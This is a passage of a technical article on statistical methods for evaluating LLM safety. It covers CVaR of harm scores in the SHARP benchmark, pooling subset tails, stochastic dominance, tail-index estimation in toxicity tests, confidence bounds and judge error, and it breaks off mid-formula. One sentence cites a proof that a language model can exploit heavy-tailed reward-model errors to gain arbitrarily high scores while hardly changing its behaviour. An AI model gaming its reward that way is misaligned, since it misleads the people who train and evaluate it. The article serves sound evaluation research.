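H is called the "union of failures" because it would be the probability of at least one failure if the four scores were probabilities of independent failures. The scores are not probabilities, and Abhishek and colleagues use H only to compare responses. With scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, H is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.748.

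The H scores of bad responses cluster near the maximum of 1. For 10 of the 11 models, the CVaR of H is between 0.96 and 1. SHARP therefore uses the log-risk L = −ln(1 − H), which has no upper limit and is the sum of −ln(1 − h) over the four dimensions. In the example, the four terms are 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.36, so L is 1.38.

The logarithm would be infinite for a score of exactly 1, so SHARP adds one millionth before taking it. This constant is tiny, but it determines how much a score of 1 adds to a prompt's log-risk. Raising one dimension's score from 0.99 to 1 can add 9.2, compared with 16.1 if the constant were one billionth. SHARP's cut-off rule puts 46 of the 901 prompts in the tail, so an increase of 9.2 in one of them would raise the model's CVaR by 0.2. A merged score reaches 1 only when all three judges give a 1, which may be rare.

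Ties at the cut-off could also have put more than 46 prompts in the tail, but Abhishek and colleagues report that the tail held 5.11 percent of the scores. That is almost exactly 46 out of 901, so ties had little effect.

### The eleven models

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR of log-risk | 95 percent interval for the CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
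| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
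| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, a way of estimating sampling error by resampling the data. Abhishek and colleagues drew 901 prompts at random from the original 901, allowing repeats, and recomputed every model's CVaR, repeating this 10,000 times. Because they used the same redrawn prompts for all the models each time, they could also calculate an interval for the difference between any two models. This interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs. Among the other 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B differ by 0.03, with an interval from −0.89 to 0.65. The two Llama models differ by 0.46, but their interval is even wider. Abhishek and colleagues therefore recommend sorting the models into risk tiers, and suggest using CVaR to exclude any model above a chosen limit.

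SHARP states in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but the table does not support this. Wherever two models' CVaRs differ by a factor of two, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. CVaR and the mean rank the models in the same order except for one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The appendix's example of a "decision flip" is a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, which rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

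The one real reversal may be only noise. The two CVaRs differ by 0.28, not much more than the 0.2 that a single capped score could add. Abhishek and colleagues leave this pair out of the six they list as most ambiguous, although two of those six have larger gaps.

The order of the models is otherwise quite robust. It did not change when Abhishek and colleagues gave the most severe judge somewhat more or less influence. Averaging the worst 10 percent or the worst 2.5 percent instead of the worst 5 percent reversed one of the 55 pairs of models in each case, a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original order. Leaving out GPT-5.1 as a judge did not change the order, and leaving out either of the other two judges reversed three pairs.

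These checks cannot detect a bias that all three judges share, and SHARP has no human ratings to compare with theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were judges as well as models under test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. The scores are not calibrated, so a CVaR of 8 does not mean twice as much harm in the world as a CVaR of 4. A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer.

Differences between prompts account for 26 percent of the variance in log-risk, compared with 14 percent for differences between models. The remaining 60 percent includes the interaction between the two and the randomness of single responses. A different mix of prompts could therefore change the results considerably, and anyone who reweights SHARP's categories to match a particular use needs to know how the categories' tails combine.

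### Why the average of subset CVaRs is too low

A second formula for CVaR makes the answer easy to derive. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, write CVaR as the smallest value that the following expression takes for any threshold t:

G(t) = t + E[(X − t)₊] / (1 − p).

Here X is the score and (X − t)₊ is its excess over t, or zero if the score is below t. E is the average over all cases. For the worst 5 percent, p is 0.95 and the divisor is 0.05.

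Raising t a little increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the excess of every case above t. As long as more than 5 percent of cases are above t, the second effect is larger and G falls. Once fewer than 5 percent are above t, G rises. G is therefore lowest at the p95, where it equals the p95 plus the average excess of the worst 5 percent, which is the CVaR. In the earlier pool of 80 percent medical and 20 percent financial questions, G is 8.4 at t = 4, 8 at t = 6 and 8.4 at t = 8, which matches the pooled p95 of 6 and the pooled CVaR of 8.

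Now fix any t. The excess over t depends only on a single score, so its average over the pool is exactly the weighted average of its averages over the subsets. The same is true of G(t). But each subset's G(t) is at least as large as that subset's CVaR, because the CVaR is the lowest value G can take there. So the pool's G(t) is at least the weighted average of the subset CVaRs. This is true for every t, including the one that gives the pooled CVaR. Hence

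pooled CVaR ≥ w₁ × CVaR₁ + w₂ × CVaR₂ + ….

The two sides are equal if all the subsets have the same p95. Otherwise no single threshold is best for every subset, and the pooled figure is usually higher, as in the medical and financial example. Unlike an average of subset percentiles, an average of subset CVaRs can understate the risk but never overstate it.

Shapiro and Li call this property concavity in the probability distribution and derive a second consequence from it. If a share ε of the cases gets an extreme score κ, the new CVaR is at least (1 − ε) times the old one plus ε × κ. However small ε is, a large enough κ can raise the CVaR by any amount, so a few scoring errors can raise it as much as a few disasters.

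### Two subsets at 20 and a pool at 28

The pooled CVaR can exceed the largest subset CVaR, even though the pooled percentile can't exceed the largest subset percentile. Suppose 1 percent of the items in subset A score 100 and the rest score 0, while every item in subset B scores 20.

| | Subset A | Subset B | Equal pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| CVaR | 20 | 20 | 28 |

The worst 5 percent of A consists of 1 percent at 100 and 4 percent at 0, with a mean of 20. In the pool, B's items replace A's zeros in the tail. The worst 5 percent of the pool is 0.5 percent at 100 and 4.5 percent at 20, so the CVaR is (0.005 × 100 + 0.045 × 20) / 0.05 = 28. With a limit of 25, both subsets would pass and the pooled suite would fail. Unequal weights can widen the gap further. If A makes up 96 percent of the pool, the pooled CVaR is about 35.

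We can still find a ceiling if each subset reports its p95 along with its CVaR. Setting t to the largest subset p95 in the formula for G gives

pooled CVaR ≤ largest p95 + weighted average of (CVaR − p95).

For A and B, the ceiling is 20 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 30, so the pooled CVaR must lie between 20 and 30. When scores cannot be negative, neither part of the ceiling can exceed the largest subset CVaR, so the pooled CVaR is at most twice that value, even if we do not know any of the p95s.

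### Why CVaR forecasts are hard to check

The same example explains a known problem with forecasts of CVaR. Suppose a forecaster predicts some summary of a model's scores on new items, and we penalise the forecast on each item by a rule that depends only on the forecast and that item's score. Statisticians call the summary elicitable if some such rule gives the true value, and only the true value, the lowest expected penalty. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the expected squared error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, describes the rules that work for percentiles and proves that no rule works for CVaR.

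The proof uses the fact that the expected penalty on a pool is the weighted average of the expected penalties on its subsets. If a forecast of 20 had the lowest expected penalty on both A and B, it would also have the lowest on the pool. The pool's CVaR would then be 20, but it is 28. Gneiting uses a slightly different pair of distributions. In one version, the first distribution has 95 percent of scores at 0, 2.5 percent at 10 and 2.5 percent at 30, and the second has 95 percent at 15 and 5 percent at 20. Both have a CVaR of 20, but mixing them equally gives 21.25.

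Percentiles pass this particular test, because subsets that share a p95 keep it when they are pooled.

Evaluators can still estimate CVaR from data, but they have difficulty comparing competing predictions of it, such as those from two cheap tests meant to predict the result of an expensive one. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that a penalty rule unsuited to the predicted figure can lead to badly wrong conclusions about which prediction was best. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes checking the forecast of the percentile first, and then the forecast of the mean beyond it. A predicted CVaR should therefore come with a predicted p95, and the same two figures give the ceiling for a pool.

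### Coherence and the bank's portfolio

CVaR's reputation for combining well comes from finance. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have and called a measure with all four "coherent". One of these is subadditivity, which means that the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is subadditive, but percentiles in general are not. This property concerns positions held together, so it does not by itself show that CVaRs from test subsets combine safely.

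But subadditivity concerns losses that are added together. For example, two loans might each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing 100. Either loan alone has a CVaR of 100. A fund that owns half of each has a 1 percent chance of losing 100, if both loans fail, and an 18 percent chance of losing 50, if exactly one fails. The worst 5 percent of outcomes for the fund are 1 percent at 100 and 4 percent at 50, so its CVaR is 60.

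If 10 percent of the items in each of two test subsets score 100 and the rest score 0, then 10 percent of the pooled items score 100, and the CVaR is still 100. Each item belongs to only one subset, so a good score in one never offsets a bad score in the other.

Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, explain the difference with a toss of a coin. To draw from a mixture, we first toss a coin to decide which distribution to use, and the toss is an additional source of risk. For CVaR and several other measures, they find that

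risk of the blended portfolio ≤ weighted average of the risks ≤ risk of the mixture.

If A and B were investments, a portfolio with half of each would lose 60 with a probability of 1 percent and 10 otherwise. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases would be 20 for the portfolio and 28 for an equal mixture of the two distributions. Calculating that figure separately for A and B and averaging the results would give 20. Variance behaves in the same way, according to *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022): blending two positions cannot raise it above the average of their variances, and mixing their distributions cannot lower it below that average.

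Bank regulation deals with the portfolio case. The Basel market-risk standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements, requires banks that use their own models to compute expected shortfall every day at the 97.5 percent level, both for the whole bank and for each trading desk the models cover. The desks' losses on a given day add up to the bank's loss, so the sum of the desks' expected shortfalls is a ceiling on the bank's expected shortfall, as long as all the figures come from the same model of the market. A safety evaluator who applies this reasoning to topics or languages will get the bound backwards, because there the average of the subset figures is a floor for the overall figure.

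### Four harm dimensions, four different tails

SHARP scores every response on all four harm dimensions and adds up the log-risks, so the dimensions are more like the bank's trading desks than like test subsets. The CVaR of the total log-risk is therefore at most the sum of the four separate CVaRs. The two are equal only if the same prompts are the worst on every dimension. Otherwise the separate CVaRs cover different sets of prompts, and no 5 percent of the responses has an average total log-risk as high as the sum.

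The published figures are enough to show this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Abhishek and colleagues report the separate tails on a scale from 0 to 1. Because −ln(1 − h) curves upwards, the average log-risk of a group of prompts is at least the log-risk of their average score. Applying this function to each published tail therefore gives the lowest value that its CVaR could have in log-risk.

| Dimension | CVaR of the score, over its own worst prompts | The same in log-risk, at least | Contribution to the CVaR of total log-risk |
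| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 0.737 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Fairness | 0.609 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ethics | 0.558 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Epistemic | 0.663 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| Sum | | 4.18 | 3.87 |

The separate tail averages for each harm category add up to at least 4.18, but the CVaR of total log-risk is 3.87. Epistemic problems have the second-worst separate tail but contribute the least to the total CVaR. They average at least 1.09 on the prompts where they are worst and 0.71 on the prompts where total log-risk is worst, so the two sets of prompts must differ.

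The last column does add up, apart from rounding, because it covers a single set of prompts. Abhishek and colleagues first selected the prompts with the highest total log-risk and then divided that total among the dimensions. The separate tails instead measure how bad each kind of harm gets by itself. A developer working on factual errors would care about the 0.663, while one trying to reduce the worst overall responses would start with bias.

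Abhishek and colleagues also found that the four dimensions are much less correlated in the tail, the worst 5 percent of prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average correlation between two dimensions is 0.81 over all prompts and 0.25 in the tail. They take this as support for the union-of-failures formula, which treats the dimensions as independent. This is weak support because selecting prompts by their total score lowers the correlation by itself. A prompt with a low bias score can only get into the tail if its other scores are high.

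### What subsets can report instead

Evaluators could also use the formula for G to decide what to publish for each subset. For a fixed threshold t, they need to report the number of items, the number scoring above t, and the sum of those items' excesses over t. All three figures can be added across subsets, so if every subset uses the same list of thresholds, anyone can calculate G for the pool at each threshold and take the lowest value.

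Suppose A and B have 1,000 items each. The pool then has 2,000 items, and 5 percent of it is 100 items.

| Threshold | Items above it (A, B) | Summed excess (A, B) | G for the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10, 1,000 | 900, 10,000 | 10 + 10,900 / 100 = 119 |
| 20 | 10, 0 | 800, 0 | 20 + 800 / 100 = 28 |
| 50 | 10, 0 | 500, 0 | 50 + 500 / 100 = 55 |

The lowest value is 28, which equals the pooled CVaR because one of the thresholds happens to be the pooled p95. In general, the result is never too low, and it is too high by at most the distance from the pooled p95 to the next threshold above it, because G rises by at most one unit per unit of t beyond the p95.

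The item counts also give a lower limit. Suppose the list contained only the thresholds 10 and 50, giving an estimate of 55. At 10, there are 1,010 items above the threshold, so G falls at a rate of 1,010 / 100 − 1 = 9.1 per unit of t. At 50, there are ten, so G rises at a rate of 0.9. G never curves downwards, so it cannot go below the straight lines that continue these two slopes. The lines cross at t = 20, where both equal 28, so the pooled CVaR must be between 28 and 55.

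As with histograms, an evaluator can apply other weights by first dividing each subset's figures by its number of items. The same table works for the worst 10 percent or 1 percent of cases, since only the divisor changes. For SHARP, thresholds from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 would keep the overestimate of any model's CVaR to 0.1 or less. This requires about 200 numbers per model and category, so the full list of scores is still simpler for a suite this small.

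### Comparing models over the whole tail

A model can have a lower CVaR than another on every subset and still have a higher one on the pool. For example, a model that scores 21 on every item has a CVaR of 21 on each subset and on the pool. The model that produced the scores in A and B does better on each subset, with a CVaR of 20, but worse on the pool, with a CVaR of 28.

Comparing models at every tail share, not only at 5 percent, prevents such reversals. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) proposed this two years before SHARP, using the theory of stochastic dominance from economics. The paper uses scores where higher is better. For severity scores, where lower is better, one model dominates another at first order if each of its percentiles is at least as low as the other's. It dominates at second order if the mean of its worst cases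 is at least as low at every tail share, up to 100 percent. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance. Anyone who prefers lower severity and is averse to risk, however strongly, will either favour the model that dominates at second order or be indifferent.

Second-order dominance can also be defined by thresholds. One model dominates another if, for every threshold t, its average excess above t is no higher than the other's. The pooled average excess is the weighted average of the subset averages, so a model that dominates another in every subset also dominates it in the pool, whatever the subset weights, as long as they are the same for both models. The reversal above could happen because neither model dominated the other on subset A, where the first has the lower average excess above 10 and the second has the lower average excess above 50.

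The drawback of this guarantee is that many comparisons have no winner. Neither Gemini 1.5 Pro nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates the other at second order, because Gemini 1.5 Pro has the better CVaR and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the better mean. Small random differences can also eliminate otherwise clear dominance.

Nitsure and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far a pair of models departs from dominance. They square the gaps between the two models' curves of tail averages and calculate what proportion of the total comes from points where the first model's curve is worse. The proportion is 0 if the first model dominates and 1 if the second does. They rank each model by its average proportion against all its competitors, and they also derive significance tests for these comparisons.

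In their main example, Nitsure and colleagues used 5,000 samples from the MixInstruct instruction dataset and combined eight automatic metrics into one number for each response. The models' percentile curves gave no clear order, but the curves of tail averages did, and Flan-T5 was the riskiest model. It ranked close to last under both orders of dominance and when ChatGPT scored the responses. It ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common way of ranking models on benchmarks.

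The subset ranks cannot be combined into a ranking for the whole suite. The proportion is not an average over items, so a model that ranks higher in every subset may not rank higher overall. Ranks also depend on which models are compared, since each model's figure is an average over its competitors. To rank models on a whole suite by this method, an evaluator would need the item scores, or would have to approximate the curves from excesses above shared thresholds.

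## A toxicity study: how many items a tail estimate needs

Two models can have the same p95 and the same CVaR and still differ in how bad their rarest responses are. The difference depends on how quickly scores beyond the p95 become rarer, which the tail index measures. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index adds any information to the mean and CVaR in toxicity evaluations. It added none on four models with up to 30,000 prompts each, and three apparent discoveries turned out to be false. Percentiles and CVaR need less data than a tail index, but many evaluation subsets are too small even for them.

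### What the tail index measures

Take a high threshold, such as the p95, and look only at the amounts by which scores exceed it. Under broad conditions, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. In this distribution, the share of excesses greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale and ξ is the tail index. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each equal increase in y cuts the share by the same proportion. When ξ is positive, the share falls more slowly and the tail is called heavy. When ξ is negative, no score can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|.

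The three invented tails below have the same p95 and the same CVaR.

| Tail index | p95 | CVaR | p99.9 | p99.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 5 | 6 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 11.1 | 74.7 |

Tail shape can also matter in training, where a reward model scores a language model's responses. Zhou cites a proof by Kwa and colleagues that if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, the language model can get arbitrarily high scores while hardly changing its behaviour.

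Averaging does not work for the tail index either. If one subset has an index of 0 and another has 0.5, the most extreme scores in the pool come almost entirely from the second, whatever its weight, so the pooled index is 0.5 at high enough thresholds. But at thresholds that are practical for a real suite, both subsets still contribute, and the pooled tail may not fit any single generalised Pareto distribution.

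### Five gates, fixed in advance

Zhou had each model complete 30,000 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, once per sentence. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The Detoxify classifier gave each completion a toxicity score from 0 to 1. About 1,500 scores per model lay above the threshold, which was set at the p95.

Before these runs, Zhou fixed the conditions for claiming that two models differ in tail shape. A pair had to pass five gates:

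1. The models have practically the same mean.
2. They have practically the same CVaR, here the mean of the worst 10 percent.
3. Each has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. The generalised Pareto distribution fits both sets of excesses, according to the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the fitted curve.
5. Moving the threshold up or down by two percentile points changes neither tail index by 0.05 or more.

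The two tail indices then had to differ by more than 0.10, and their 95 percent confidence intervals could not overlap.

To pass either of the first two gates, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie within a set tolerance of zero. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small sample rarely reveals one. The tolerances are 0.10 for the mean and 0.20 for CVaR on the logit scale, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the toxicity score. For a typical completion, 0.10 is the difference between scores of 0.0030 and 0.0033.

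The third gate rests on a formula for the sample size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two tail indices, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each model needs at least

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / d²

scores above the threshold. Zhou gives these values for a ξ of 0 and a threshold at the p95:

| Difference in tail index | Scores above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model |
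| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These are minimums, because the two final criteria are stricter than the test behind the formula. Zhou ran simulations with 80 trials per setting. With 1,500 scores above the threshold, pairs with a true difference of 0.15 met both criteria in 90 percent of trials. Pairs with a true difference of exactly 0.10 met both in at most about 46 percent of trials, even with larger samples, and pairs with no true difference did so in at most 4 percent.

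### A difference of 0.28 that shrank to 0.009

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the prompt to see whether this changed the tail. The tail index rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. The fit passed the Anderson–Darling test at every noise level. With 30,000 prompts, the same two indices were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

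The pilot had only 100 scores above each threshold, so it would have failed the third gate. The standard error of a difference between two tail indices is about (1 + ξ) × √(2/n), or 0.26 here, so the apparent effect was barely larger than one standard error. The confidence intervals were 0.24 to 1.00 without noise and 0.65 to 1.33 with it, which also overlap widely.

Even the larger run had a standard error of about 0.07, small enough to rule out a difference of 0.28 but not one of 0.10. By the formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 when ξ is near 0.9 takes about 113,000 prompts.

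### A heavy tail below a ceiling of 1

With 30,000 prompts, the four models had tail indices between 0.91 and 1.21, which would normally indicate very heavy tails. These values are impossible for scores that cannot exceed 1, because a positive index implies no upper limit and an index of 1 or more implies an infinite mean. At the fourth gate, the Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for every model except Qwen. When Zhou raised the threshold to the p99, Mistral-Nemo's index changed from 1.21 to −1.01.

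This happens because Detoxify's scores bunch up just below 1. Of Mistral-Nemo's scores above its p99, 14 percent were above 0.9 and 9 percent were above 0.95. Zhou prints three of the model's completions: a violent threat in a story (0.9956), a sports fan's rant (0.9951) and a quoted argument (0.9978). Scores this high hardly distinguish one toxic text from another.

The logit scale spreads such scores out, turning 0.9951 into 5.31 and 0.9978 into 6.12. On this scale, with the threshold at the p99, the tails were no longer heavy. Their tail indices were −0.004, −0.055, −0.099 and −0.179, and all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test.

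A tail index therefore depends on the scoring scale as well as the model. Percentiles are safer because the logit keeps scores in the same order, so the p95 of the transformed scores is the transformed p95. Means and CVaRs do not convert this way, and two models can swap ranks on CVaR when the scale changes. Subsets that report CVaR must therefore use the same original scale and the same transformation before anyone combines them.

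Zhou also rescored the completions by how improbable they were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for every model at each of three thresholds. The highest-scoring completions included website code, boilerplate and a stray end marker. These are different kinds of text rather than increasingly bad cases of one kind, so there was no reason to expect a single curve to fit them.

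### One threshold out of five

After switching to the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds from p95 to p99. At p97, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates and met both final criteria, with a difference of 0.139. No pair did so at any other threshold. An evaluator who had looked only at p97 could have published this difference as a finding.

The fifth gate rejected it. Across thresholds from the p70 to the p98.5, Qwen's tail index had a standard deviation of 0.168, larger than the supposed difference between the models. But the evidence for the rejection is weaker than the paper suggests. Zhou writes that Qwen's index at both the p95 and the p99 differs from its value at the p97 by more than 0.05. The published values at the p97 and p99 are 0.008 and −0.004, a difference of 0.012, so only the p95 can have triggered the gate.

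### How far the negative result reaches

For the final comparison, Zhou used the p99 threshold on the logit scale, chosen after seeing the data because it was the only threshold at which the generalised Pareto distribution fitted all four models. Five of the six pairs failed the first or second gate, so they could not show whether tail shape adds anything to the mean and CVaR. The remaining pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Doubling the tolerances admitted two more pairs, but neither met the final criteria.

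However, 30,000 prompts leave only 300 scores above the p99, fewer than the 500 that the third gate requires. By the formula, only differences of about 0.23 or more can be detected reliably with a sample of that size. The Anderson–Darling test is also easier to pass with 300 scores than with 1,500. Zhou cautiously interprets the result as a failure to detect a difference in the one pair available, and the small number of scores is another reason for caution.

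The study covers one set of prompts and four fairly small open models. No real pair of models has passed the whole protocol, so it is unclear how well the protocol would detect a genuine difference. Still, an evaluator with a typical suite can probably leave out the tail index, because a subset of 100 items has only five scores above its p95, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands the table lists as necessary.

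### Bounds on a failure rate and a percentile

An evaluator can bound failure rates and percentiles without assuming any shape for the tail, but the bound depends on which items it is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the items in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If only the benchmark's items matter, choosing them causes no sampling error, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the model's responses and the scoring. The bounds below are for the wider population and assume that the items are independent random draws from it.

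Suppose that none of n items fails. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 percent and solving for r gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 901 items the bound is 0.33 percent, and for 100 items it is 3 percent. In the first section's example, none of the ten medical items scored 6 or more, but this only shows that the true share is below 26 percent. (At such a small n, the approximation 3/n is too high.)

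The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here because it has zero width when no item fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in standard software.

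For a percentile, one of the sorted scores can serve as the bound. The largest of n independent scores is below the true p99 only if all n are, and the probability of that is at most 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5 percent once n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so a 95 percent upper bound on the p99 requires at least 299 independent items.

| Percentile | Items needed for a 95 percent upper bound |
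| --- | --- |
| p90 | 29 |
| p95 | 59 |
| p99 | 299 |
| p99.9 | 2,995 |

A subset of 100 items is too small to give a 95 percent upper confidence bound on its p99. Its largest score is above the true p99 with only 63 percent confidence, so the only safe bound is the top of the severity scale. The highest percentile that 100 items can bound with 95 percent confidence is about the p97. If a suite of 1,000 items is split into ten equal subsets, none of them can bound its own p99, although the full suite could bound the p99 for its own mix of items.

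Engineers use the same calculation when they cannot test every unit. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives an example with 15 measurements, in which the largest measurement is an upper bound on the p95 with only 54 percent confidence. Reaching 90 percent confidence would take 45 measurements. A tighter bound requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and Zhou's false positives show how such assumptions can go wrong.

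Larger samples also allow a two-sided interval. With 901 items, the number of scores at or below the true p95 averages 856, with a standard deviation of 6.5. That number will be between 843 and 869 about 95 percent of the time, so the true p95 lies roughly between the 843rd and 869th scores, counted from the lowest.

### A band around the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all percentiles at once. With 95 percent confidence, the measured F(x) is within

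Δ = √(ln 40 / (2n))

of the true F(x) at every x. For 901 items, Δ is 4.5 percentage points, far more than the error of a good quantile sketch. For 100 items it is 13.6 points.

In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues derive intervals for percentiles and CVaR from this band. All the intervals hold simultaneously with the same 95 percent confidence, so an evaluator can look at any number of percentiles without further correction.

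The band is convenient, but in the tail it is less precise than the method that targets one percentile. For the p95 of 901 items, its interval runs from the 816th score to the 897th, about three times as many ranks as the interval above. It needs about 18,400 items to give an upper bound on the p99, compared with 299 for the single-percentile method.

The band can do even worse for CVaR, because it allows for an unseen 4.5 percent of cases at the very top of the scale. If all 901 items scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, the upper bound on CVaR would be 9.05. The no-failure bound is much tighter here. It allows at most 0.33 percent of cases to be above 0, so CVaR would be under 0.7 even if all of those cases scored 10. On a scale with no upper limit, neither method can bound CVaR from above.

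Coarse scales cause a different problem. Budde and colleagues describe a distribution with half its scores at 1 and half at 2. The true median is 1, but any sound method will give an upper bound of 2, no matter how large the sample is. Similarly, a percentile's interval can remain one level wide when severity scores are whole numbers.

### Standard errors for CVaR, and where the bootstrap fails

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a large-sample standard error for the CVaR of bounded scores. It is calculated by raising every score below the sample p95 to the p95, taking the standard deviation of the result, and dividing that by 0.05 × √n.

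Suppose that 1,000 items have a p95 of 2, and that the 50 scores above it are forty 4s and ten 10s. CVaR is 5.2. Raising the lower scores to 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.88, so the standard error is 0.88 / (0.05 × 31.6) = 0.56. The 95 percent interval runs from 4.1 to 6.3. With 100 items in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.8 to 8.6. Its lower end is below the sample's p95, which suggests that the approximation doesn't work with so few items.

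Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead, as SHARP did for its CVaR intervals, but it only resamples observed scores. A bootstrap interval for a percentile therefore never extends beyond the largest observed score. With 100 items and a continuous scale, all 100 scores are below the true p99 in 37 percent of samples. The interval then misses the p99, so its actual coverage is at most 63 percent, regardless of its stated confidence level. When no item fails, both ends of the bootstrap interval for the failure rate are zero.

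SHARP's CVaR averages 46 scores, so the bootstrap is more reliable there. It still cannot account for failures that never appeared in the sample. A failure that affects one prompt in 1,000 has a 41 percent chance of being absent from a random set of 901 prompts.

### Items that resemble one another

Evaluation items are often related. They may be rewordings of one scenario, questions about one document, or attacks built from one template. If a model fails on one related item, it will probably fail on the others, so these items carry less information than the same number of unrelated items.

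When items come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between items in the same group, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. For 60 scenarios with five wordings each and a ρ of 0.5, the variance is three times as large, so the 300 items estimate the mean about as precisely as 100 independent ones would. The same formula applies to an exceedance rate, with ρ measuring how often related items exceed the threshold together.

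The 299-item rule requires independent items, and these 300 are not independent because they reword 60 scenarios. An evaluator could pick one wording at random from each scenario, but 60 independent items can bound only the p95. PNNL's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits*, a guide to testing buildings for contamination, warns that the method suits areas where nobody expects hot spots. An attack template that works on most of a subset's items is the equivalent of a hot spot.

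A standard correction for groups multiplies related items' deviations from the mean and adds the products to the variance. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were still unreliable in small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. They also point out that a suite's total size does not justify using large-sample formulas for its subsets, because results from different tasks do not come from a single distribution.

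### Judges and prompt wording

Adding items does not remove errors that all the items share. For example, if a language model scores the responses, a different judge might have given all of them higher scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured such effects using three judges on 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the overall score. Disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent, and judges' differing reactions to the wording of their instructions for 12.4 percent. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

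An interval that doesn't account for the judge becomes less reliable as the number of items grows, because it narrows around one judge's average, which may differ from the target. In Messing's simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses, the usual 95 percent intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons but contained the target only 78 percent of the time with 2,000.

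A judge who is equally harsh on every model does no harm to a comparison of mean scores, though it can decide whether a model meets a fixed limit. Comparisons suffer when judges disagree about which model is better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates the two effects using 350,000 judgments. With one run per item, the error variance of a model's score relative to other models is

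A / (items) + B / (judges) + C / (items × judges),

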